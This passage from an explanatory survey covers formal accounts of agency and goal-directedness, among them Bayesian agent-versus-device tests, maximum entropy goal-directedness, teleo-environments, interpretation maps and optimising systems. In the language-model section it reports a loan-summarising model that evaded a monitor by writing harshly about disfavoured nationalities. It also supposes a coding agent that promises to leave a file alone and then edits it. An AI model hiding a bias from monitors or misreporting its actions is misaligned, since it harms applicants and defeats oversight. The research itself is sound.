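| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

An agent need not be efficient. A system that takes a slow route to the blue balloon can still be an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there at all.

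When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scored 92.14, much worse than the device mixture. To model the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change goals at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, so changes become rarer over time. The score fell to 30.30, which puts the odds in favour of an agent at several hundred trillion to one. Changes must be rare because an agent that could adopt a new goal at every step would fit any path.

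Orseau and colleagues point out that a simple reflex predicts the wall-following triangle's path without any desire to avoid walls, though one might be tempted to say it has that desire. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four candidate goals, so the result is weaker than it looks. The experiment shows that the reflex explains the path better than a wish for a balloon does, but not whether it explains the path better than a wish to avoid walls would.

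The random path shows a difference between the formal model and Dennett's definition. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but assigning each of the four moves an equal chance would have scored $100\ln 4 = 138.6$, better than either mixture. The formula only compares the two kinds of explanation, and both can predict poorly. Dennett also requires the predictions to be reliable, so a high probability of agency meets his definition only if the agent mixture itself predicts well.

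### A worked example

Suppose that the triangle climbs a corridor shaped like a staircase. It moves right, then up, then right again, for ten steps, and each step is the only best one for one of the four balloons. That balloon has a weight of 1/4, and ten optimal steps out of ten have probability 1/11, so

$$M_g \ge \tfrac14\times\tfrac1{11}=0.0227.$$

The true value is slightly higher if the other balloons explain any part of the path.

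Now take a very crude device model, which ignores both its surroundings and its own last move. It chooses among the four actions with fixed but unknown probabilities, and the observer averages over all the possibilities. For five moves right and five up, the average is

$$M_d=\frac{3!\;5!\;5!}{13!}=\frac1{72\,072}\approx 0.000014,$$

and the probability of agency is $0.0227/(0.0227+0.000014)=0.9994$.

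A device that remembers its last action does better, because "right" always follows "up" and "up" always follows "right". Each of these two situations occurs five times and always has the same outcome, which contributes $3!\,5!/8!=1/56$. Together they give

$$M_d=\tfrac1{56}\times\tfrac1{56}=\tfrac1{3136}\approx 0.00032,$$

and the probability of agency falls to 0.986. This counts the first step as if it had followed a move up. If the start is a situation of its own, $M_d$ is 1/7840 and the probability is 0.994.

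The triangle took the same ten steps in each calculation. The odds in favour of agency fell from about 1,600 to one to about 70 to one only because the observer considered better devices. They could fall much further, because even the device with a memory has to learn from the path that the moves alternate, whereas the agent model computes the right moves from the map. If the observer had included the rule "alternate right and up" from the start and given it a weight above about 1/44, the odds would have favoured the device mixture. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to put the triangle in a corridor with a different shape, where the alternating rule and the goal lead to different moves.

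Orseau and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this problem, in which the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. One of these programs works out the best route to a given goal and follows it, so every agent is also a device. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of the planning program, however long the observer watches. They suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which would count against devices that plan. But the agent mixture isn't penalised for its planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The line between agents and devices therefore depends partly on which calculations the observer penalises.

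### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system belongs to one of two classes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but measures how strongly a system's behaviour points to a given goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming it is pursuing that goal than by guessing at random.

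The hypothesis has to allow for incompetent agents. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) The resulting set $\Pi_U$ covers every degree of success at the goal $U$, from the worst to the best, and adds no other assumptions about behaviour. The goal-directedness of the real policy $\pi$ is the score of the member of the set that predicts it best:

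$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac1{|D|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it depends on, and $|D|$ is the number of options. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit.

For one choice between left and right, where right is better, a policy that chooses at random scores 0. A policy that goes right 90% of the time scores

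$$1+0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.53,$$

and one that always goes right scores 1. Regular behaviour isn't enough for a high score. If cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but its goal-directedness towards the cheese is 0, because no degree of interest in the cheese would predict its choices better than chance.

When a task has many steps, MacDermott and colleagues find the best predictor with an algorithm that adjusts a single number $\beta$, the rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the predicted policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal one. The algorithm works in four steps:

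1. Start with a guess for $\beta$.
2. Calculate backwards from the last step how much utility each action can be expected to lead to, and let the predicted policy favour actions with higher values, more strongly for larger $\beta$.
3. Compare the expected utility of the real policy with that of the predicted policy. Raise $\beta$ if the real policy does better, and lower it if it does worse.
4. Repeat until the two agree, and compute the score.

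If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the utility function, which can be represented by a neural network, for instance. The search may stop before it finds the goal that predicts best, so the result is only guaranteed to be a lower bound. The algorithm also requires trying out policies in the environment, and recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for anything its decisions can't affect. They also prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, the system scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. An analyst can therefore find signs of a goal without looking far into the future, but can't use the measure to distinguish a final goal from a step the system always needs to reach it.

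The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it one square up. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took an optimal policy and made between 10% and 90% of its actions random. Goal-directedness fell towards zero as the randomness increased, both for the true goal and for the best goal the algorithm could find.

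In the other experiment, the policy was always optimal, but the target grew from one square to four. Goal-directedness towards the true goal fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have succeeded and success was less informative. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the experimenters' goal, even though the policy was optimal for that goal.

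### Accidents and very small behaviours

The rock that happens to fit a pipe is a problem for both methods. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock always has that size, so it gets the maximum score for the goal of stopping the water, $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure shows how unlikely it is that a system does well by accident. But with enough rocks and pipes, some rock will fit somewhere, and an observer who notices it afterwards will find its success just as improbable as that of a purpose-built plug. The definition allows the modeller to treat a rock's size as a decision, though one could object that it isn't one. Kenton and colleagues would ask instead whether the rock would have been a different size in a wider pipe.

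Oddly, a system that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best. The miswired thermostat from the test cases scores as high for keeping a comfortable temperature as a correctly wired one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score. This would distinguish the two thermostats, but the miswired one would still count as strongly directed against comfort because of a wiring mistake.

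Very small behaviours leave nothing to compress. Recording one choice between left and right takes one bit, and any description that mentions a goal will be longer. In the balloon world, after a single step that is best for exactly one of the four balloons, both mixtures give that step a probability of 1/4, so the probability of agency stays at one half. MEG can assign the full bit to one choice, but it doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal. Specifying one of four goals takes two bits, which is more than one binary choice could save. The thermostat is a borderline case for the same reason, since its behaviour consists of two responses to two conditions and stating the goal takes at least as many bits as stating the rule.

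A person who makes one deliberate choice and then dies still seems to have been an agent. Dennett could reply that the pattern includes what the person would have done in other circumstances. That is reasonable, but it makes most of the relevant evidence behaviour that nobody observed. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

Unobserved behaviour matters even more in arguments about dangerous AI. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) recommends that safety researchers stop asking whether a system is an agent and ask how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, objected in a comment that arguments about catastrophic risk concern what a system will do in circumstances that have never arisen. Success in familiar circumstances doesn't by itself show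 that the stance will work in new ones. jbkjr replied that one can require the model of the system's goals to stay accurate in new situations, but agreed that any reason to expect this must come from further assumptions about how the system works. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment.

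*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from such problems that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because once an observer has fixed the goals, devices and situations to consider, the model's fit is as objective as any other fact about the system. The worked example suggests that the choice of devices is the harder part to defend, since neither the triangle nor Bayes' rule determines it.

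### Language models

Levine finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for describing and predicting AI agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) also adopts it, and explains why it is harder to apply to language models than to animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of them can usually infer the third. The observer can be fairly confident about an animal's desires, such as food and safety, and can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. Its apparent beliefs change with the prompt, and a description of a situation may prompt it to play a role.

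One example from Smith and colleagues is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. One explanation is that the model plans to conceal its bias, which would make it an agent. Another is that it is a device with a reflex, acquired in training, to write more harshly about some nationalities. The summaries alone don't show which explanation is right. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely because the training task was so narrow, but to test this they recommend changing what the model is told and checking whether its behaviour changes as a planner's would.

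It is easier to judge whether goals predict a model's behaviour when the model acts through tools. In a pure conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so nobody can compare what it says with what it does. A coding agent provides better evidence because it might, for example, promise to leave a file alone and then edit it. MacDermott and colleagues give a technical reason for preferring effects to words. If any goal concerning a system's own outputs is allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also advise including the user's instruction among the variables that define the goal, since an agent that does whatever the user asks may otherwise seem to have no consistent aim.

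### Whether prediction needs reference

An observer can apply all three versions of the definition without examining the system's internal states. For example, to measure how goal-directed a mouse is towards cheese, the observer must be able to tell where the cheese is, but doesn't need to check whether anything inside the mouse represents the cheese.

Dennett explicitly says that observers attribute beliefs to a system once they find that the intentional stance works on it, and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. What these states refer to depends on how the system is connected to the world. A thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler. If someone attached it to a water tank instead, the same state would be about the water level. If the device also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability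 to buy fuel, it could do far fewer other jobs without being changed, and its states would have more definite contents. Dennett doesn't need this account of reference to decide whether the thermostat is an agent.

Dennett also denies that a pattern in behaviour must match a pattern inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must correspond to structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett replies that a system can follow a good rule without representing it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Smith and colleagues take the extreme case of a language model that looks up every answer in an enormous stored table. It would pass a behavioural test even though its internal states had no structure that matched its apparent beliefs. No such machine could exist in practice, because storing every response of even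 an older model like GPT-3 would take more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system would have to produce its answers with far less storage, and Dennett expects this to involve representations. He regards that as a probable discovery about how agents work, not as part of what makes them agents.

Mistakes are the hardest case for this position. The agents in the balloon experiments know the whole map, but suppose the triangle walks into a dead end on its way to the blue balloon. It may have slipped, it may want something in the dead end, or it may be acting on a map that lacks a wall. To test the last explanation, the observer can add agents with mistaken maps to the mixture and see how well they predict the path. Orseau and colleagues allow for agents whose model of the environment is imperfect. These maps are part of the observer's hypotheses, so the calculation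 doesn't require the triangle to have a state that refers to the wall.

However, different combinations of map and goal may predict the same steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a result that experiments on behaviour can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly, that the observer can design the environments, and that the environment is fully observable. Full observability removes most of the difficulty, because an agent that sees everything relevant has little to be mistaken about.

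If two combinations of beliefs and goals both fit everything the system would do in any situation, Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them correct. An analyst usually has a more limited record, in which the triangle that wants something in the dead end and the triangle with a faulty map have behaved alike so far. They would behave differently if someone corrected the map. The analyst can run that experiment, again without a theory of reference, or can open the system and look for the map. To recognise an internal state as a mistaken map of the maze, the analyst would have to know what the state refers to.

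## Assigning beliefs and goals to a system's behaviour or states

An analyst who can't tell what a system's internal states refer to can still ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would fit its behaviour. Researchers in the "as-if" programme study this question mathematically, without taking a position on whether the system really has those beliefs and goals. Some computer scientists call a thermostat an agent, while Dretske and others reply that it only behaves like one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) want a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, whichever side is right.

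Like Dennett, they see attributing beliefs and goals as an optional way of describing a system. But they require only that the description be consistent, meaning that an ideally rational agent with those beliefs and goals could behave exactly as the system does. The description doesn't have to predict the system's behaviour better than a mechanical one would.

### Policies and teleo-environments

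McGregor and colleagues describe a system's policy as a transducer. In the companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a transducer as a pair

$$\pi=(p,t).$$

Here $p$ gives the probability of each possible next output. For each output that can occur and each input, $t$ gives a new transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on. The definition of a transducer therefore refers to transducers, but a mathematical technique called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous.

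A transducer specifies the system's response to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any record of past behaviour could show. But it does not describe the mechanism that produces those responses, so a chess network and an enormous table that lists the same moves have the same transducer.

A **teleo-environment** $e$ is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor values. At each step it also produces a signal that means either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. Let $S(\pi,e)$ be the probability that success occurs at least once when the policy $\pi$ interacts with $e$. The teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for $\pi$ if

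$$S(\pi',e)\le S(\pi,e)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

To attribute $e$ to a system is to say that it believes its surroundings work like $e$ and wants success to occur at least once, so $e$ alone represents both the beliefs and the goal. By contrast, inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, usually treats the environment as known.

The definition does not refer to the system's real environment. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner has the same policy as one correctly wired to a heater, so the same attributions are permissible for both. An observer may say that the miswired thermostat wants a comfortable room and wrongly believes that it controls a heater, or that it knows it controls an air conditioner and wants the room to be uncomfortable.

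### Why behaviour alone can't identify agents

Every system has at least one permissible attribution of beliefs and a goal. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, success never occurs, so every policy has the same success probability, zero, and all policies are optimal. An observer can therefore attribute to the falling stone a goal and the belief that nothing it does will achieve that goal.

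This attribution is useless for prediction because it fits any behaviour equally well. An attribution is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one under it, since anyone who knows the attribution can then work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because its success probability is an average of those of the policies it mixes. If a system flips a fair coin to choose between two policies that succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.6, it succeeds with probability 0.7, so it would do better to follow the first policy every time. If the two policies were equally good, each would do as well as the mixture.

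For a deterministic policy, one can construct a suitable environment by punishing every deviation. For example, let success occur with probability 1/2 at each step while the system has followed the policy, and send the system to the doom environment after its first deviation. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system that deviates on its third move has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 7/8. The environment must also produce every possible sensor value with some probability, or part of the policy would go untested. The system must never be able to infer that it has already succeeded, because its later actions would then make no difference and other policies would be just as good.

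If any combination of beliefs and goals is allowed, the systems that some combination can specify are just the deterministic ones, and determinism has little to do with agency. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for behavioural tests of agency. The rock in the pipe qualifies as such a system because it always stays still, and an observer can attribute to it the belief that any movement would be fatal to its plans. A language model that picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities doesn't qualify, though it would if it were set always to pick the most likely word.

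The theorem shows how much the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues depends on which beliefs and goals the observer considers, though it does not refute that comparison. If the observer in the balloon experiments had also considered the hypothesis of an agent that believed it had to turn at every wall or fail for ever, that hypothesis would have predicted the wall-following triangle's path as accurately as the reflex did. A behavioural test therefore needs some way to exclude or penalise such attributions, which the behaviour itself doesn't provide.

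The link with determinism also depends on comparing the system with every possible policy. If the comparison includes only policies without memory, a random policy can be uniquely optimal. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory, a driver must pass one motorway exit and take the next, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. A driver who always turns off will leave too early, and one who never does will miss the exit. Flipping a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best that any policy without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits on the policies compared may help to identify the more useful attributions, but they have only begun to study them.

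### Beliefs that assume success hasn't happened yet

An agent's beliefs should change as it receives information. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after any number of steps is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update conditions on the system's actions and the sensor values it has received, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. It also conditions on success not having occurred yet, even though the system can't observe this and it may be false. They call the rule value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the usual name for keeping beliefs about a changing situation up to date.

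They explain the extra condition with an example. On the first step, a system either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y. On the next step, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y.

| Second action | Chance of success on the second step | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
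| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

Ordinary updating leaves the system 90% confident that it is in X. If it then maximised its chance of future success, it would choose A. But the goal is to succeed at least once, and A brings success only if the system has already succeeded. If the system also conditions on not having succeeded, it rules out X, becomes certain that it is in Y, and chooses B.

Taken literally, this certainty would mean that the system is badly misinformed, because the odds are nine to one that it is in X. The attribution makes more sense as a summary of the cases in which the system's next action matters. A person in the same position might be fairly sure they had already succeeded and still prepare for the case in which they hadn't.

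Under another permissible attribution, the system updates its beliefs in the ordinary way. McGregor and colleagues change the teleo-environment so that the success signal can occur only once. The system is then 90% confident that it is in X, but it still chooses B because it has nothing left to gain in X. Its behaviour is the same under both attributions, although it is certain of Y under the first and thinks Y unlikely under the second. Even a complete description of behaviour therefore doesn't determine how confident a system is.

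Value-laden filtering doesn't always work for systems with limited memory. The proof assumes that a system can follow one policy until a particular sequence of events occurs and then switch to another, but a system with little memory may be unable to record that the sequence has occurred. The driver with the coin is one such system, and no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits the driver's policy.

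### What the framework leaves out

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks an important part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They can identify which attributions are permissible but can't rank them. For example, attributing to a system the belief that it will fail unless it does exactly what it does is as permissible as any other attribution, though they doubt this would often help explain a real agent.

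The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations. Someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. These are different beliefs, partly because it takes arithmetic to get from one to the other. A teleo-environment represents only the situation in which both are true. McGregor and colleagues think that a theory of how systems process information would have to represent the difference, particularly to explain why systems hesitate or make mistakes. The difference would matter for a language model that answers one version of a question correctly and an equivalent version incorrectly.

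### Interpretation maps

Other work in the as-if programme assigns beliefs to a system's internal states instead of its behaviour. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start with a machine whose state changes as it receives inputs. An **interpretation map** $\psi$ assigns a belief to each state. When the machine is in state $y$, it is interpreted as believing with probability $\psi(h\mid y)$ that the outside world is in state $h$.

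The interpreter also chooses a model $\kappa$ of how the outside world works. It gives the probability $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$ that a world in state $h$ moves to state $h'$ and sends the machine the input $s$. The map and the model together determine what the machine expects to happen next:

$$\psi(h',s\mid y)=\sum_h \kappa(h',s\mid h)\,\psi(h\mid y),\qquad \psi(s\mid y)=\sum_{h'}\psi(h',s\mid y).$$

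The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$,

$$\psi(h',s\mid y)=\psi(s\mid y)\,\psi(h'\mid y').$$

Dividing both sides by $\psi(s\mid y)$ gives Bayes' rule, so the belief assigned to the new state must be the one a rational reasoner would reach from the old belief after receiving $s$. If the belief assigned to the old state gives $s$ zero probability, both sides are zero and the machine may move to any state.

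A thermostat with two states provides a simple example. A cold reading puts it in state C and a warm reading puts it in state W, whatever state it was in before. Suppose C means certainty that the room is cold and W means certainty that it is warm. In the model, the room is cold or warm with equal probability at each step, and the reading is always correct. The machine then expects a cold room and a cold reading with probability 1/2, and a warm room and a cold reading with probability 0. A cold reading has probability 1/2 and leads to C, so the condition requires

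$$\tfrac12=\tfrac12\times1\quad\text{and}\quad 0=\tfrac12\times0.$$

Both equations hold, and the same calculation works for warm readings.

However, the thermostat has many other consistent interpretations. In a model where readings are correct only 90% of the time, C has to mean 90% confidence that the room is cold. The condition then requires $0.45=0.5\times0.9$ and $0.05=0.5\times0.1$, which also hold. In a model where readings are always wrong, C means certainty that the room is warm. The hypotheses could even be about whether a door in another town is open, as long as the door determines the reading in the model. How the thermostat moves between its states doesn't favour any of these interpretations.

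Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of two kinds of input, which one can think of as heads and tails. On one interpretation, it is estimating the bias of a coin and starts out considering every bias equally likely. After three heads and one tail, it expects heads next with probability 2/3. On another interpretation, it knows that the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time and is working out which. The same four tosses then make it 90% confident in the coin that favours heads, and it expects heads next with probability 0.7. Both interpretations are consistent because the machine only keeps counts and never outputs a prediction.

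The consistency condition excludes some interpretations. If every state of a machine can follow every other state whatever the input, then an interpretation must give all the states the same belief, which means the machine never learns anything. The condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so a thermostat with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to the wrong state would lose all its interesting interpretations. This is a serious weakness for an account of real devices, since almost any physical component can fail. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate Bayesian reasoning, which might tolerate such faults, but their definition requires the reasoning to be exact.

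The condition also does not require the beliefs to be true. A machine that reasons correctly in one environment has the same consistent interpretations after someone moves it to an environment where its conclusions are false. Allowing false beliefs is an advantage over theories on which a state represents whatever it currently carries information about.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) relates interpretation maps to the control-theory principle that, under certain conditions, a controller that copes with outside disturbances must contain a model of their source. The paper describes this connection as surprising because control theorists and Bayesian statisticians mean quite different things by "model".

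### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs isn't an agent, because it has no goal and takes no action to achieve one. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision problem in which the agent receives only clues about the state of the world. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of a hidden state and an action. The goal is to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

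An interpretation of a machine as solving a POMDP has to meet two conditions. First, the beliefs assigned to its states must update by Bayes' rule, with a model that now includes the effects of the machine's actions. Second, in every state $m$, the machine must do what is best according to the belief assigned to that state:

$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Here $\omega(m)$ is the machine's output and $\pi^*$ is the POMDP's optimal policy, which maps beliefs to actions. Biehl and Virgo use the term "agent" for the machine together with the POMDP. The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist physically, and the machine never receives the rewards.

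Suppose the two-state thermostat turns a heater on in C and off in W. Let the reward be 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one unheated, and 0 otherwise. In the crude model above, the heater doesn't affect later temperatures, so the best action is the one with the higher immediate reward. If C means certainty that the room is cold, turning the heater on is optimal, and the thermostat meets both conditions.

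If the interpreter reverses the beliefs, C means certainty that the room is warm. The thermostat still turns the heater on in C, so it no longer acts optimally for comfort. But if the interpreter also reverses the rewards, so that the goal is to heat warm rooms and leave cold ones alone, the thermostat meets both conditions again. The requirement of optimal action therefore rules out some combinations of beliefs and goals, but it doesn't determine either one.

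Biehl and Virgo also give a more complicated example, based on a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpreter reads as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below about 0.12 and another when it is higher. So their definition also covers machines with a continuous range of beliefs.

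In Biehl and Virgo's framework, an action doesn't have to affect anything real. A machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states influence the hidden states of the model. They point out that such "actions" exist only within the interpretation.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also assigns beliefs about the outside world to a system's internal states. But McGregor and colleagues observe that its supporters tend to look for a single correct assignment rather than all the consistent ones. These supporters try to derive it from how the system and its actual environment normally vary together.

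In the version that Virgo and colleagues discuss, a physical system and its surroundings consist of external states $\eta$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\mu$. The sensory and active states form a boundary, which Friston calls a Markov blanket. It separates the inside from the outside in a statistical sense:

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid s,a)=p(\eta\mid s,a)\,p(\mu\mid s,a).$$

Someone who already knew the state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The derivation also assumes that the probabilities of the states no longer change over time.

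To find the belief that goes with an internal state, one calculates the average internal state and the average external state for each sensory state. Pairing the two averages gives a function $\sigma$ from internal to external states. For example, suppose a metal strip bends 2 millimetres on average for each degree on a sensor, and the air outside is on average 5 degrees colder than the sensor. A strip bent 40 millimetres then corresponds to a sensor at 20 degrees and outside air at 15, so the belief assigned to the strip is a bell curve centred on 15 degrees.

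Friston claims that the internal states of such a system will appear to carry out approximate Bayesian inference about the outside. They do this by reducing free energy, which measures, among other things, how far the assigned belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. The theory also offers an account of agency, because it treats changes in the active states as deliberate actions. The account is very broad, and according to McGregor and colleagues, supporters have discussed assigning mental states to non-biological systems since the earliest papers.

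*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), by Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, challenged several steps in the derivation. It showed that different papers define the Markov blanket in ways that aren't equivalent, and it gave counterexamples to the original argument. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied the same year that these observations concerned an early formulation. They discussed which connections between the groups of states are compatible with the blanket and distinguished exact from approximate inference.

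In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the assumptions on simple linear systems and found that they held only for a narrow range of systems. They also objected that the derivation confuses the change in the average state with the average of the changes in state. These can differ even in a simple system, because what a system does next may depend on its history.

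Later versions of the principle drop some of the original equations and rely on the statistical boundary alone. Virgo and colleagues point out that external states may then influence internal states directly, so one can no longer simply treat the sensory states as the inputs from which the system learns.

Error is also a problem for the original theory. The system's model comes from its actual environment, so Biehl and Virgo conclude that the model can't differ from that environment. A single belief can still be wrong, for example on a day when the air is unusually cold for a given sensor reading, but the system can't be wrong about how its environment normally works. If someone wore image-flipping glasses for long enough, the long-run averages would include their effect, and the calculation would treat the flipped image as normal. Parr (2022), commenting on the paper by Aguilera and colleagues,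 allowed the model to differ from the real environment. This makes systematic error possible, but then something other than the environment has to determine which model the system has.

### How these methods bear on reference

Checking whether a teleo-environment or an interpretation map is consistent does not require a theory of reference, because the interpreter provides the content. When an interpreter says that state C is about the temperature of a room, "room" is a label for a variable in the interpreter's model. The equations constrain how the beliefs change and which actions go with them, and they would still hold if the interpreter replaced every mention of the room with a door in another town.

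An instrumentalist about representation can accept this result, because on that view a useful and consistent attribution is all there is to having a belief. The instrumentalist still needs a standard of usefulness that rules out interpreting a stone as an agent that has given up hope, and McGregor and colleagues don't provide one. A realist has to find some further fact that makes one interpretation correct. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a designer intended a particular interpretation of the machine's dynamics or that evolution selected for it. A thermostat's designer chose a sensor that responds to the air in the room, which is a good reason to interpret the thermostat's state as being about the room rather than the distant door.

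The free energy principle uses statistics to determine what a state refers to, but statistics don't fully determine this either. The external states include everything outside the boundary, so if the strip's bending correlates with the temperature of the room, the weather and the time of year, the calculation assigns the strip beliefs about all three.

Interpretation maps could still make experiments on AI systems more demanding. In the grid experiment described earlier, the researchers trained a probe to read a map of the grid from a language model's internal activity. They could also check whether this map changes as Bayes' rule requires when the model sees a new part of the grid, and whether the model's moves are sensible given the map. A map that never guides the model's moves would probably fail the second check, even if a probe can read it. Passing both checks would be better evidence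 that the model uses the map, but wouldn't by itself show that the map is about this grid rather than something else with the same structure.

None of these checks depends on how the system came to have its states. A designed thermostat and an accidental arrangement of metal that moves between the same states would have the same consistent interpretations. Biehl and Virgo note that this differs from the definition of Kenton and colleagues, which considers the process that created the system.

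## Agents as systems that respond to changes in the world

Some definitions of agency compare what happens now with what would happen if someone interfered with the system or its surroundings. In the simplest of these, all that matters is whether the outcome stays the same. Kenton and colleagues consider the process that created the system, because that process would have produced a different system in a different world. For example, an engineer would have wired a thermostat differently if heaters cooled rooms.

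### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an **optimising system** as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a computer running a program that finds the square root of two. The program starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Builders with a blueprint are similar, since they will replace a wall that somebody removed. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

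Optimisation comes in degrees. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier.

The falling stone from the test cases is a weak optimising system, for the same reason as the ball. The rock in the pipe isn't one, because it holds water back but doesn't return to its place if someone dislodges it. It resembles the bottle cap Flint discusses, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out. A chess network that produces one move and stops doesn't qualify by itself, but the network together with a board and a weaker opponent probably does, since their games tend towards winning positions for the network whatever the opponent tries.

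A room with a thermostat and a heater qualifies too. A room where someone has wired the thermostat to an air conditioner instead also qualifies, within limits. If that room starts a little too cool, it gets colder until the air conditioner can cool it no further, and warming it slightly only delays this. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or intentions, so under it the second thermostat is part of a system with a different target and can't be called mistaken.

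The definition also does not identify which part of the system is the agent. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts it off at the base, but Flint cannot divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint also considers a person who is trying to make money and would fail without a liver, and compares asking whether the liver is optimising for money to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This answer is reasonable for the liver, but a safety analyst often needs to know which component of a system to change.

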